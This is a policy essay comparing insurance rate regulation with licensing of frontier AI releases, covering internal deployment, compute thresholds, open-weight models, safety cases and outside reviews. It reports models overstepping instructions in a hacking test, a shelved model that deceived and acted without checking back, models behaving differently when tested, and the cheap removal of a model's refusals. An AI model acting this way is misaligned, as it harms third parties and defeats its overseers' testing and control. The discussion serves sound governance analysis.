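A regulator who is trying to be fair can still favour a company, because the company supplies most of the information. Some of the evidence on utility returns suggests guesswork more than favouritism. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that regulators tend to approve returns in round numbers, even though a quarter of a percentage point on $1 billion of equity is worth $2.5 million a year. A captured regulator could easily grant 10.37%, so this preference suggests habit. Rode and Fischbeck found that average returns stayed around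 10% long after interest rates had dropped. In each year from 2010 to 2015, few returns were far below 10% and the spread above it was wider, as if regulators treated 10% as a floor.

Comparing new and experienced regulators is a better way to tell the two apart. If close contact with companies led to capture, long-serving regulators should be the most generous. Chakravarthy, McDermott and White instead found that experienced regulators were much better at keeping inflated test-year costs out of rates. Adam Fremeth and Guy Holburn similarly found that, in US electric rate reviews from 1980 to 2000, regulators were tougher on utilities when they faced a smaller information gap, for example because they had served longer. Some of this may be selection, since states may replace poor regulators sooner.

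Staffing probably matters for the same reason. Staff numbers vary enormously between commissions, according to a table in Joskow's 2024 article on incentive regulation. In a rate case, a small commission faces a utility that can charge customers for much of the cost of its lawyers and expert witnesses. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis cite Talley and Azgad-Tromer's *Utility of Finance* (2017), among other work, on commissions' lack of financial expertise.

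Ignorance and capture can also go together. A company that wants a weak regulator can lobby the legislature to give it a small budget. If commissioners then have no time to check the company's filings, the company doesn't need to bribe them. The Revolving Door Project tracks commissioners' careers and underfunded insurance departments, but it hasn't shown that one causes the other.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cooling-off laws address regulators' motives but don't help a commission that has no financial analyst. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest more financial training, a formula that automatically updates the return on equity, and changes to the timing of rate cases. A formula would help with either problem, since it would leave less to regulators' judgment and stop utilities from benefiting by waiting.

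### Do paid intervenors help?

Intervenors should protect against both problems. They can find errors that an overworked regulator would miss, and a commissioner who does favours for a company has to do so in front of an opponent. California goes further than most states by making the insurer pay an intervenor's fees if it contributes substantially to the decision. These fees have totalled about $23 million since 2003.

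Consumer Watchdog, which works on more of these cases than any other group, estimates that public challenges to home insurance filings saved up to $2.25 billion. If the challenges caused even 2% of those savings, they saved customers about twice the total fees. The International Center for Law & Economics, which favours loosening California's system, counters that intervention adds expense and delay. In the state's figures for 2017 to 2020, the 10 contested home insurance filings took 177 days longer on average than the 244 uncontested ones.

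Consumer Watchdog chooses its cases and prefers filings with large requests and doubtful assumptions. The department would probably have taken longer over those filings anyway, and would probably have cut some of the requests without help. Both comparisons therefore overstate the effect of intervenors, whether it is the delay that critics blame on them or the savings that Consumer Watchdog credits to them.

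Insurers that expect a challenge may also pad their requests, which inflates the savings figure. But the figure understates savings by leaving out insurers that asked for less because they feared a challenge, including some of those that stay just below the 7% hearing threshold. Researchers often handle such problems by comparing cases on either side of a cutoff, but that wouldn't work here because insurers choose which side to be on.

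Even if intervenors caused the whole difference, they would not be why California is slow. The ten contested filings out of 254 would add only seven days to the overall average, and the uncontested filings took more than four times the recent national median of 35 days.

For an individual insurer, the delay can still be expensive. The company in the earlier example, with $1 billion in premiums and costs that grow 10% a year, would lose about $58 million more if its filing took 337 days instead of 160. Its customers would save that amount, at least until the company cut back its sales. If the challenge also reduced the approved increase by five percentage points, customers would save roughly another $50 million a year. Whether the public gains depends on whether the insurer needed the money, which can't be judged from the length of the delay or the size of the cut.

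Intervenors also have their own interests. Consumer Watchdog earns fees by contesting rates, and it mostly represents people who already have policies. Homeowners who can't find an insurer might prefer a higher rate and more choice, but only insurers regularly make that case in rate proceedings.

California has tried to limit intervenors' role. In 2025 Commissioner Lara proposed tighter conditions for paying them, and in 2026 the department adopted the new review process that Consumer Watchdog's Carmen Balber criticised for shutting out the public. The department wants faster decisions so that insurers will sell more policies. Figures from 2017 to 2020 suggest that the average filing would be decided at most a week sooner, while the largest and most contested could be decided months sooner. An outsider's objections also help customers most in those contested filings, and a commissioner has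 the most to gain there by pleasing either side. Without an intervenor, these reviews would be a little more like the government's secret reviews of AI models in 2026, which no outsider could contest, although insurers' filings would still be public.

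## How would AI developers respond to a release licence?

Developers would probably keep some models in-house, stay just under the law's size limits, or improve a model in steps too small to need review. Each of these could raise risk because people would be using a powerful model that nobody outside the company had examined. Developers might also release abroad first, and customers might buy from foreign companies, but these responses would mostly move business abroad. Neither the US nor the EU has required a release licence by law, so the evidence comes from other rules and from the events of 2026.

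### Keeping a model in-house

A licence that applies only to public release leaves a developer free to use an unlicensed model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that AI companies would increasingly restrict outside access to their best models. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most expensive staff, so a company that automates their work gains a lead and can use it to get further ahead. Selling the model would give competitors the same help.

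A slow licence would strengthen this incentive. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). A review of 35 days, the national median for home insurance filings, would take up between a fifth and two-fifths of that lead. A review of 225 days, California's median, would be longer than the whole lead, so a cheaper rival could match the model before it went on sale. The developer could use the model for its own research during the review.

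Companies' behaviour so far only partly fits the prediction. Anthropic limited Mythos to chosen institutions in about 15 countries because it thought the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, not because a law required approval. It later sold the public version, Fable. Companies need revenue to pay for their next models, which probably limits how long they can hold one back. However, outsiders can't count the models a company never announces.

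Developers might respond to a release licence by keeping models for internal use, much as State Farm stopped accepting new home insurance customers in California. But a house that State Farm doesn't insure can't cost it anything, whereas thieves can steal an unreleased model, and the model can cause harm inside the company. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successor.

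Sharing a model only with chosen partners probably lowers risk, because it keeps the model's hacking abilities away from most criminals. Using it only in-house to speed up AI research probably raises risk, because the company would rely most on the model that outsiders knew least about.

Developers' responses would depend partly on the wording of the law. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals and found most definitions of "deploy" could cover more than public release. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but it also regulates internal use. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that gave partners confidential access could delay publishing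 its report on the model, but only if it sent the report to Commerce first.

### Releasing in another country first

AI companies have been willing to leave out a large market, at least for a while. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, while Ireland's privacy regulator asked questions. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its Llama models that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. These cases involved privacy law and general uncertainty, though, and the EU did not require approval for the models. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their models in China, but US-China rivalry probably explains that better than China's rules do.

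A developer facing an American licence might launch in Tokyo or London first, but no developer has done this to avoid a release rule. Launching abroad first would not avoid the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties, because the bill covers models that a developer makes available in "interstate or foreign commerce". If a release licence used the same wording, a developer would have to move its company, staff and computing power abroad to avoid it, which would be much harder than changing a launch date.

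Developers could respond to a release licence by launching abroad first, much as insurers have retreated from strict states. An insurer that leaves California no longer affects houses there, but a model launched abroad may still reach Americans. If the developer offers it as an online service, it can block American users, so the main effect is that foreign customers get the product first. If it publishes the weights, Americans can download them the same day. A foreign launch would therefore raise risk mainly when the developer published the weights.

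*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding open-weight models, says that Chinese AI services for the public must go through security assessments and register their algorithms. But these rules don't let the government recall copies of published weights held abroad. A Chinese company can therefore face strict supervision at home while anyone in the world runs its model.

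### Staying below the legal threshold

Laws often use size to decide which developers to regulate, and a developer can try to stay just below the limit. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act measured size only by revenue, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could have trained a frontier model without having any duties under the Act. The bill that reached Congress instead applies its basic duties to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever their revenue.

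It closed the gap only for those basic duties. The higher tiers require both revenue and spending above a threshold, as these invented developers show:

| Revenue, past three years | AI spending, past three years | Largest model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 billion | Above 10^26 | Frontier developer |
| $60 million | $8 billion | Above 10^26 | Large |
| $30 billion | $9 billion | Above 10^26 | Large |
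| $30 billion | $12 billion | Above 10^26 | Very large |
| $30 billion | $12 billion | Below 10^26 | None |

The developer in the first row would not have to publish a safety framework, pay for an audit or register. If it never released its model, it would not have to publish a report on it either, and its only duty would be to report serious incidents. A company that keeps its models in-house earns nothing from them, so it could stay indefinitely below the tiers whose rules cover risks from internal use.

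The bill makes the financial thresholds fairly hard to manipulate. Spending counts however a company records it in its accounts, which blocks one tactic utilities use before a rate case. Utilities can also shift costs into a test year, but the bill would add up three years of figures and recheck them every month. It also counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, so a company can't stay below the thresholds by splitting itself up. As drafted, though, the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", probably by mistake, so a subsidiary that a company owns directly might not count.

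A deeper problem is that the computing threshold misses some of the ways developers now improve models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that lawmakers chose such thresholds when developers improved models mainly through larger initial training runs. Those runs needed huge amounts of chips and energy, so regulators could tell which few companies to watch. Developers have since found other ways to improve a model, such as having it reason for longer before it answers. The extra computing this takes each time someone uses the model does not count as training.

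The FRONTIER Act deals with part of the problem by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model further by rewarding good results. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the bill covers the model, although neither stage alone would exceed the threshold. But if the developer gets the same improvement by letting the model reason for longer instead of using reinforcement learning, the total stays at 7 × 10^25 and the bill does not cover the model.

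A developer could also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. The definition of a frontier model doesn't clearly count the computing that went into the larger model. The drafters knew about distillation, because an emergency order against a model would normally also cover later models trained largely on its outputs. More efficient training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Under the bill, officials must consider efficiency when they review the threshold, but they may only raise it, even though greater efficiency would usually be a reason to lower it.

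No developer is known to have kept a model small to avoid a legal threshold. The closest example in rate regulation is insurers requesting 6.9% rate increases to stay below California's hearing threshold, which anyone can see because the filings are public. The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to publish how much computing they used, and a developer just below its threshold would not have to publish anything, so outsiders may never find out if models cluster there.

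Developers who avoid a licence by keeping training compute below its threshold would probably raise risk. They can probably now make up for the lower compute with other methods, so the public would get an equally dangerous model without the safeguards. If a model's ability depended mostly on training compute, avoiding the threshold would do little harm, because the model would be weaker.

### Splitting one advance into several updates

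A licence has to exempt small updates, or the regulator would need to review every bug fix. The FRONTIER Act exempts changes to an existing model unless they amount to a "substantial modification", which it defines as "a significant change in how such model is deployed". Its examples are publishing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. None of these clearly covers further training that makes the same model much better at hacking. That might count as a new model, but the bill doesn't define "new".

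Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to write more detailed criteria. If it exempted any update that raised a model's score on a hacking test by less than 10%, a developer could release eight updates that each raised the score by 9% and almost double the score without a review. Insurers use the same method when they file repeatedly for 6.9% increases. Commerce could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model it had fully reviewed, not with the previous update.

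This response is also only a prediction, and it would be hard to prove because developers already release frequent updates for commercial reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then two more GPT-6 models, and it planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A regulator could not easily tell whether a developer with this schedule was avoiding review or working quickly.

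Splitting a release into small updates would let people notice problems with one update before the next arrives. But it would probably still raise risk on balance, because the regulator would review the first version and customers would eventually use something quite different. The FRONTIER Act would limit this risk for very large developers, because their verification organisations would have to tell Commerce within seven days of concluding that changes to a model had invalidated an earlier assessment. Smaller developers would not have this outside check.

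### Customers switch to Chinese and open models

Many American companies already use Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this trend, based on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the trend to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to that of leading American systems.

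According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models each day for about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost at once, but replacing one would take up to six months. Anysphere built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

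Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the main website for open-weight models. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, so spending figures would not include their use of Chinese models.

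Companies had begun switching to cheaper Chinese models before the government restricted any model's release. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). In June 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million output tokens (pieces of text) from its best model, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable.

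Use of Chinese models jumped in the month when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* used data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between more than 400 models. In the last week of June, OpenRouter customers used 25 trillion tokens on Chinese models, more than double the number at the end of May and 78% more than they used on American models.

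The shift to Chinese models is weaker evidence about the ban than the headline suggests. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February, and a strong new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came out in the same month. Coinbase, one of the best-known companies to switch, said it wanted to cut costs. OpenRouter's figures also sort tokens by the model's country, not the customer's, so they don't show what American companies did. Total use of American models may have kept growing, too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that use of both open-weight and closed models grew after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

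Customers have a reason to want a model that no government can switch off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that an official order can, at any time and without notice, cut off a model that runs on its developer's servers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) found that interest in Chinese open models pulled ahead most around when the US restricted exports of advanced computing technology. The timing is consistent with customers protecting themselves, but doesn't prove that they were.

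A release licence would delay some American models, giving customers more reason to look elsewhere. But if the government settled its objections before launch, it would have less reason to withdraw a model after customers had come to rely on it, as it did in June.

The insurance equivalent is the growth of California's FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort, as private insurers left. The state can measure that shift by counting the plan's policies, but a similar shift to downloaded models would be harder to measure because no one can count the copies.

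Most customers who switch models only move business from one developer to another. An Airbnb guest faces little extra danger if Qwen answers a question about a refund. However, the committees worry about long-term dependence on China and compare the trend with the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment.

The danger comes from the most capable open models. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that, for an estimated $4,400, people could reduce how often Zhipu's model refused harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public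 reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks that autumn.

These models would exist with or without an American licence, so the licence would not create this risk, but they would reduce the licence's benefit. Holding back an American model with strong hacking abilities might give defenders only about five months to prepare before criminals could download something similar. The risk would grow if the licence moved enough revenue to unregulated developers to speed up their work. Shinichi Takayanagi of Boston Consulting Group told Nikkei Asia that cheap open models could also force American companies to cut prices and neglect safety.

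The committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. They also want suppliers to list the models in their products. Rules like these apply to American buyers, whom the government can regulate more easily than Chinese developers.

### Restraint without a licence

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, although no law required it to hold the model back. Researchers had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

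OpenAI's cancelled launch is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable launch over safety, but weaker evidence of how often. OpenAI already had a strong product to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and it released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling would have been much more expensive if a competitor had been well ahead. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the results itself, so if a slightly better model had passed, outsiders could not have told whether the pass was justified. A company that cancels a launch also still has the model and may go on using it.

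Insurers sometimes do something similar when they withdraw a rate filing. But they have a regulator questioning them, while OpenAI stopped before anyone outside the company had a formal chance to object.

A licence could make developers less cautious about releasing models. A developer with doubts about a model might apply anyway and treat approval as proof that the model was safe enough. The regulator would know less about the model than the developer, so it might approve some models that the developer would otherwise have held back. Nobody has evidence of this for AI. A licence that left developers responsible for harm after approval would give them a reason to keep applying their own standards.

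## Can a model release be justified the way a rate can?

A developer can justify a release in the same general way that an insurer justifies a rate, by giving an outsider evidence and an argument to check. But the developer's argument will be much weaker, because an insurer can point to thousands of past claims, while a developer has to show that a disaster that has never happened is unlikely enough. If the developer is wrong, many of the victims may never have used the model.

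### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to a legal standard for this judgment. A developer's safety measures would be acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Licensed verification organisations would apply this test in their regular assessments, not to each release. A catastrophe means a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

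Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $5 billion. The table shows the expected harm, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost.

| Chance of a catastrophe | Expected harm if it would cost $100 billion | Expected harm if it would cost $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.01 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
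| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $100 billion |

The model passes if its expected harm is below $5 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, its probability must therefore be below 1 in 200. An assessor who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 would pass the model, and one who puts it at 1 in 100 would fail it.

Past releases can't show which assessor is right. Suppose developers have released 50 similar models without a catastrophe. That would happen 95% of the time if the risk were 1 in 1,000 per release, and 61% of the time if it were 1 in 100, so the clean record is only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 600 releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 200, and by then the newest models would be very different from the oldest. By contrast, the car insurer in the earlier textbook example, with 7,500 claims on 150,000 cars, knows its claim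 rate is 5%, give or take about a tenth of a percentage point.

The bill's standard also leaves assessors to decide how many dollars a death is worth and whether the developer's profits count as benefits. Read literally, the standard would allow a model with $5 billion in benefits even if the model were certain to cause $2 billion in damage.

Rate regulators also have to judge probabilities that past data can't settle, such as the wildfire risk in State Farm's filing. AI assessors don't always need a precise figure either. If a model is plainly too weak to help anyone make a weapon, its risk is so far below the acceptable limit that an error by a factor of ten wouldn't matter. This reasoning works for weak models, but licences are meant for strong ones. Wildfire simulations also start from data on real fires and the houses they burned, and no comparable data exist for a catastrophe caused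 by AI.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has already written something like a filing. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that there is little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, then reviewed it.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the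 public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

California's insurance department did something similar when it accepted a 17% increase for State Farm without endorsing the company's methods. But State Farm's next filing will cover much the same business, while METR's agreement rested on what the models could not yet do, so it is little help in judging a more capable successor.

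The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it did neither. METR had far more access for its November work on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

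Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. State Farm also fought for months over confidential material, but Consumer Watchdog's actuary still had enough data to calculate a different rate.

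The reviews have had some effect on the filings. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. Insurers also revise their filings after a regulator objects, but Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to release anything.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which weakens any evidence that comes from testing them.

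### Can a safety case replace a loss record?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers could file one where an insurer would file claims data. The misalignment part of Anthropic's report has this form. It breaks the conclusion into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

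Suppose a developer argues that three things would have to go wrong before a disaster. It estimates a 5% chance that the model is secretly misaligned, a 10% chance that such a model could do catastrophic damage, and a 40% chance that safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives 0.2%, or 1 in 500, which is below the 1-in-200 threshold. If each estimate is half the true figure, the real risk is 10% × 20% × 80%, or 1.6%, which is more than three times the threshold. The estimates may also be linked, because a model that is good at hiding its aims is probably good at evading monitors.

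A safety case is still useful, because a reviewer can challenge each step separately. Jurkovic and colleagues could accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it, because they could see which parts of the argument the conclusion depended on. They could not have done this with a bare assurance that the model was safe.

An insurer can correct its forecast as claims come in, but a developer can't correct a safety case that way. If a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 500 and nothing happens, the estimate could still be ten times too low. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field is not ready for auditors, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

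Drug regulators partly solve a similar problem by often approving drugs on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour growth that stands in for an outcome such as survival. AI testers can likewise count smaller failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were switched off. With only 43 runs, the true rate in that setup could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

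That does measure a common failure, but nobody can convert it into the chance of a catastrophe among ordinary users. Doctors can check whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but there have fortunately been no AI catastrophes against which to check the smaller failures. The FRONTIER Act would at least start a record by requiring developers to report model thefts, losses of control and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A safety case could then cite the number of such incidents and what stopped each one.

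### Who pays for a mistake

When a regulator allows too high a rate, the company's customers are harmed, and its billing records show how much each one overpaid. A dangerous model could harm anyone if a government allows its release. The people affected by the British hacking test were not Anthropic's customers and had not agreed to take part.

The benefits and harms of a release go to different people. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard, a model could pass because its users gain more in total than other people are likely to lose. Insurance law's ban on unfair discrimination limits how a company may divide the cost, but the bill's standard has no equivalent.

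Defenders of the comparison can answer that rates affect outsiders too. If a rate is too low and the insurer fails, people injured by its customers may go unpaid. Homeowners in safe parts of California helped cover the FAIR Plan's losses, and people in lenient states probably helped cover losses in strict ones. Regulators therefore have some practice in protecting people who take no part in setting rates. But these outsiders lose money, and a state can spread financial losses across millions of people in a way that it can't spread deaths.

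Groups like Consumer Watchdog also argue for policyholders, even if imperfectly. It is harder to say who would speak for everyone a model might harm, including people in other countries. Under the bill, those people would also have trouble suing the assessor afterwards. Licensed verification organisations would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The immunity doesn't extend to the developer.

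### Refunds and published weights

State Farm can refund its landlord customers with interest, but nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them. An emergency order against a model under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model, but it would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights.

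The contrast is much smaller for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the government can order it offline, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Under the bill, an order could also restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access. Withdrawing a model can prevent further attacks but can't undo one that has already happened.

Rate decisions aren't always reversible either. A refund doesn't bring back an insurer that left the state, and customers may pay for an unnecessary substation for 40 years. Refusing or delaying a release can also do permanent harm. If a model would have helped find a treatment six months sooner, nothing can undo the deaths of patients it would have saved in those months. A regulator therefore can't always treat refusal as the safe choice. Still, the worst errors in rate regulation are expensive, while wrongly allowing a developer to publish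 weights could cause a disaster with no remedy, so the evidence for publishing weights should be much stronger than for a service that the developer can switch off.

### Reviews that outlast the product

A model goes out of date quickly, so a review as slow as California's typical home insurance review could end after the developer had replaced the model. Even METR's reviews have trouble keeping up. Its November conclusions were about models that Anthropic had in mid-July.

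Drug companies tolerate far longer delays. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) gives an average of twelve years from preclinical testing to approval for drugs, compared with three to seven years for medical devices. A drug company can recover the cost because a patent protects its sales, whereas an AI developer's rivals may catch up within months.

Rate regulation has the same problem in a milder form. State Farm waited almost 25 months for a final decision on a rate that it must revisit within 11 months. The wait was bearable only because the company was already charging an interim rate. Customers kept their cover during the review, just as AI users would keep the previous model. Those users would lose only the new model's improvement over the previous one while they waited, though that could still be a large loss.

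A reviewer could save time by starting before the model is finished, as drug regulators do when they follow a company's trials. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, want developers to make a safety case before development begins. A reviewer could assess the developer's security and testing plans that early, but the most important evidence, about what the finished model can do, would still come at the end.

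### The conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto, and they describe the conditions that made it workable for drugs. The table below compares those conditions with their account of frontier AI and with insurance rates.

| What the regulator needs | Drugs | Frontier AI | Insurance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
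| A clearly defined product | A molecule | A model whose risk changes with further training or added software | A price |
| Known companies | Yes | Mostly, though cheaper training could add many more | Yes, all licensed |
| Tests that measure the risk | Trials for known harms, with many patients | Few established indicators of catastrophe | Past claims, except for rare disasters |
| A view of the testing | Registered trials | Developers test in private and document it unevenly | Standard accounts and filed data |
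| A way to stop unapproved activity | Doctors, insurers and police all help | Hard, especially abroad, though large training runs need visible amounts of computing | Easy, since customers see their bills |

Insurance rates meet the conditions about as well as drugs do, and in some respects better. That counts against borrowing from rate regulation, because its success may depend on conditions that AI lacks. Carpenter and Ezell consider the two most serious gaps to be enforcement and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. They add that people tend to test for what they can already imagine. Before 2008, for example, regulators' stress tests of US mortgage lenders did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

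Licensing may be possible even before testing methods are mature. The US government gained the power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale in 1906, began reviewing them before sale in the 1930s, and did not require proof that they worked until 1962. The testing methods developed along the way. The power to refuse approval also produces evidence, because a company that needs approval will run more tests than it otherwise would, and run them the way the regulator wants. An insurer has claims data whether or not anyone regulates it, but an AI developer may produce good safety evidence only if it needs that evidence to launch.

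Much of that pressure disappears after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. They also acknowledge that learning gradually is risky, because the first serious AI catastrophe might be hard to recover from.

Supporters of aviation-style certification think a government can approve complex products without waiting for a record of disasters. Mark and Scher describe how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, then separately approves the manufacture of copies. They argue that a similar system could control the training of a model, online access to it and the publication of its weights. They also borrow from nuclear regulation, which requires a company to get permission both to build a reactor and to operate it, and to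 install features that prevent accidents. For AI, these features might include isolating a model from outside networks.

The reply works best on the problem of defining the product. A regulator could certify one version of a model with specified safeguards, as the FAA certifies one design, and require a new application for major changes. The reply works less well on measurement. Engineers know a great deal about how metal, engines and software fail, and investigators study every airliner crash. Even so, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX after tests that took less than two years. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world had to correct the mistake by using a second power, the power to ground planes already in service.

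Mark and Scher also concede that federal rule-making may be too slow for AI, and that Congress would have to pass a law first. They think an AI licence would need to be more flexible than earlier approval systems have been.

### When to approve first and when to correct later

Henry and colleagues analyse this choice mathematically. In their model, a new product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The regulator assigns a probability q to the product being good and revises it as evidence arrives. Before launch, the company pays for tests. It should abandon the product if q falls below one cutoff and launch it if q rises above a higher one. After launch, actual use provides more evidence, and the product should come off the market if q drops below a third cutoff.

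The company earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw the product. A government can change this by making the company pay for harm (liability), ordering bad products off the market (withdrawal), or requiring approval before launch while keeping the power to order withdrawal.

The best combination of liability, approval and withdrawal depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If the company captures all the benefit, making it pay for the full damage is enough, because its interests then match society's. If other people gain much of the benefit, full liability discourages companies from testing and launching useful products. Henry and colleagues find that the regulator should then drop liability and rely on approval and withdrawal, with lenient standards for both. This seems to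 favour an easy licence for AI, since its supporters expect benefits far beyond developers' revenue.

But this argument for leniency assumes that withdrawal works. Henry and colleagues extended an older model, in which the decision to adopt is final, by letting the regulator reverse it. Their version roughly fits a hosted AI model, while the older one fits published weights.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being good and bringing $10 billion in benefits, and a 5% chance of being bad and causing $400 billion of harm over its life. If the model is hosted, the regulator notices the problem and withdraws a bad model after a tenth of the harm has occurred. A review before launch would catch four out of five bad models, but the delay would reduce a good model's benefits by a fifth.

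| Type of release | Expected value if released at once | Expected value if reviewed first |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with withdrawal possible | $7.5 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Published weights | −$10.5 billion | $3.6 billion |

For the hosted model, the review is slightly worse than releasing at once and correcting later, but for published weights it turns a large expected loss into a gain. A review would be worth more if it were faster or caught more bad models, and worth little if a bad model could easily pass its tests.

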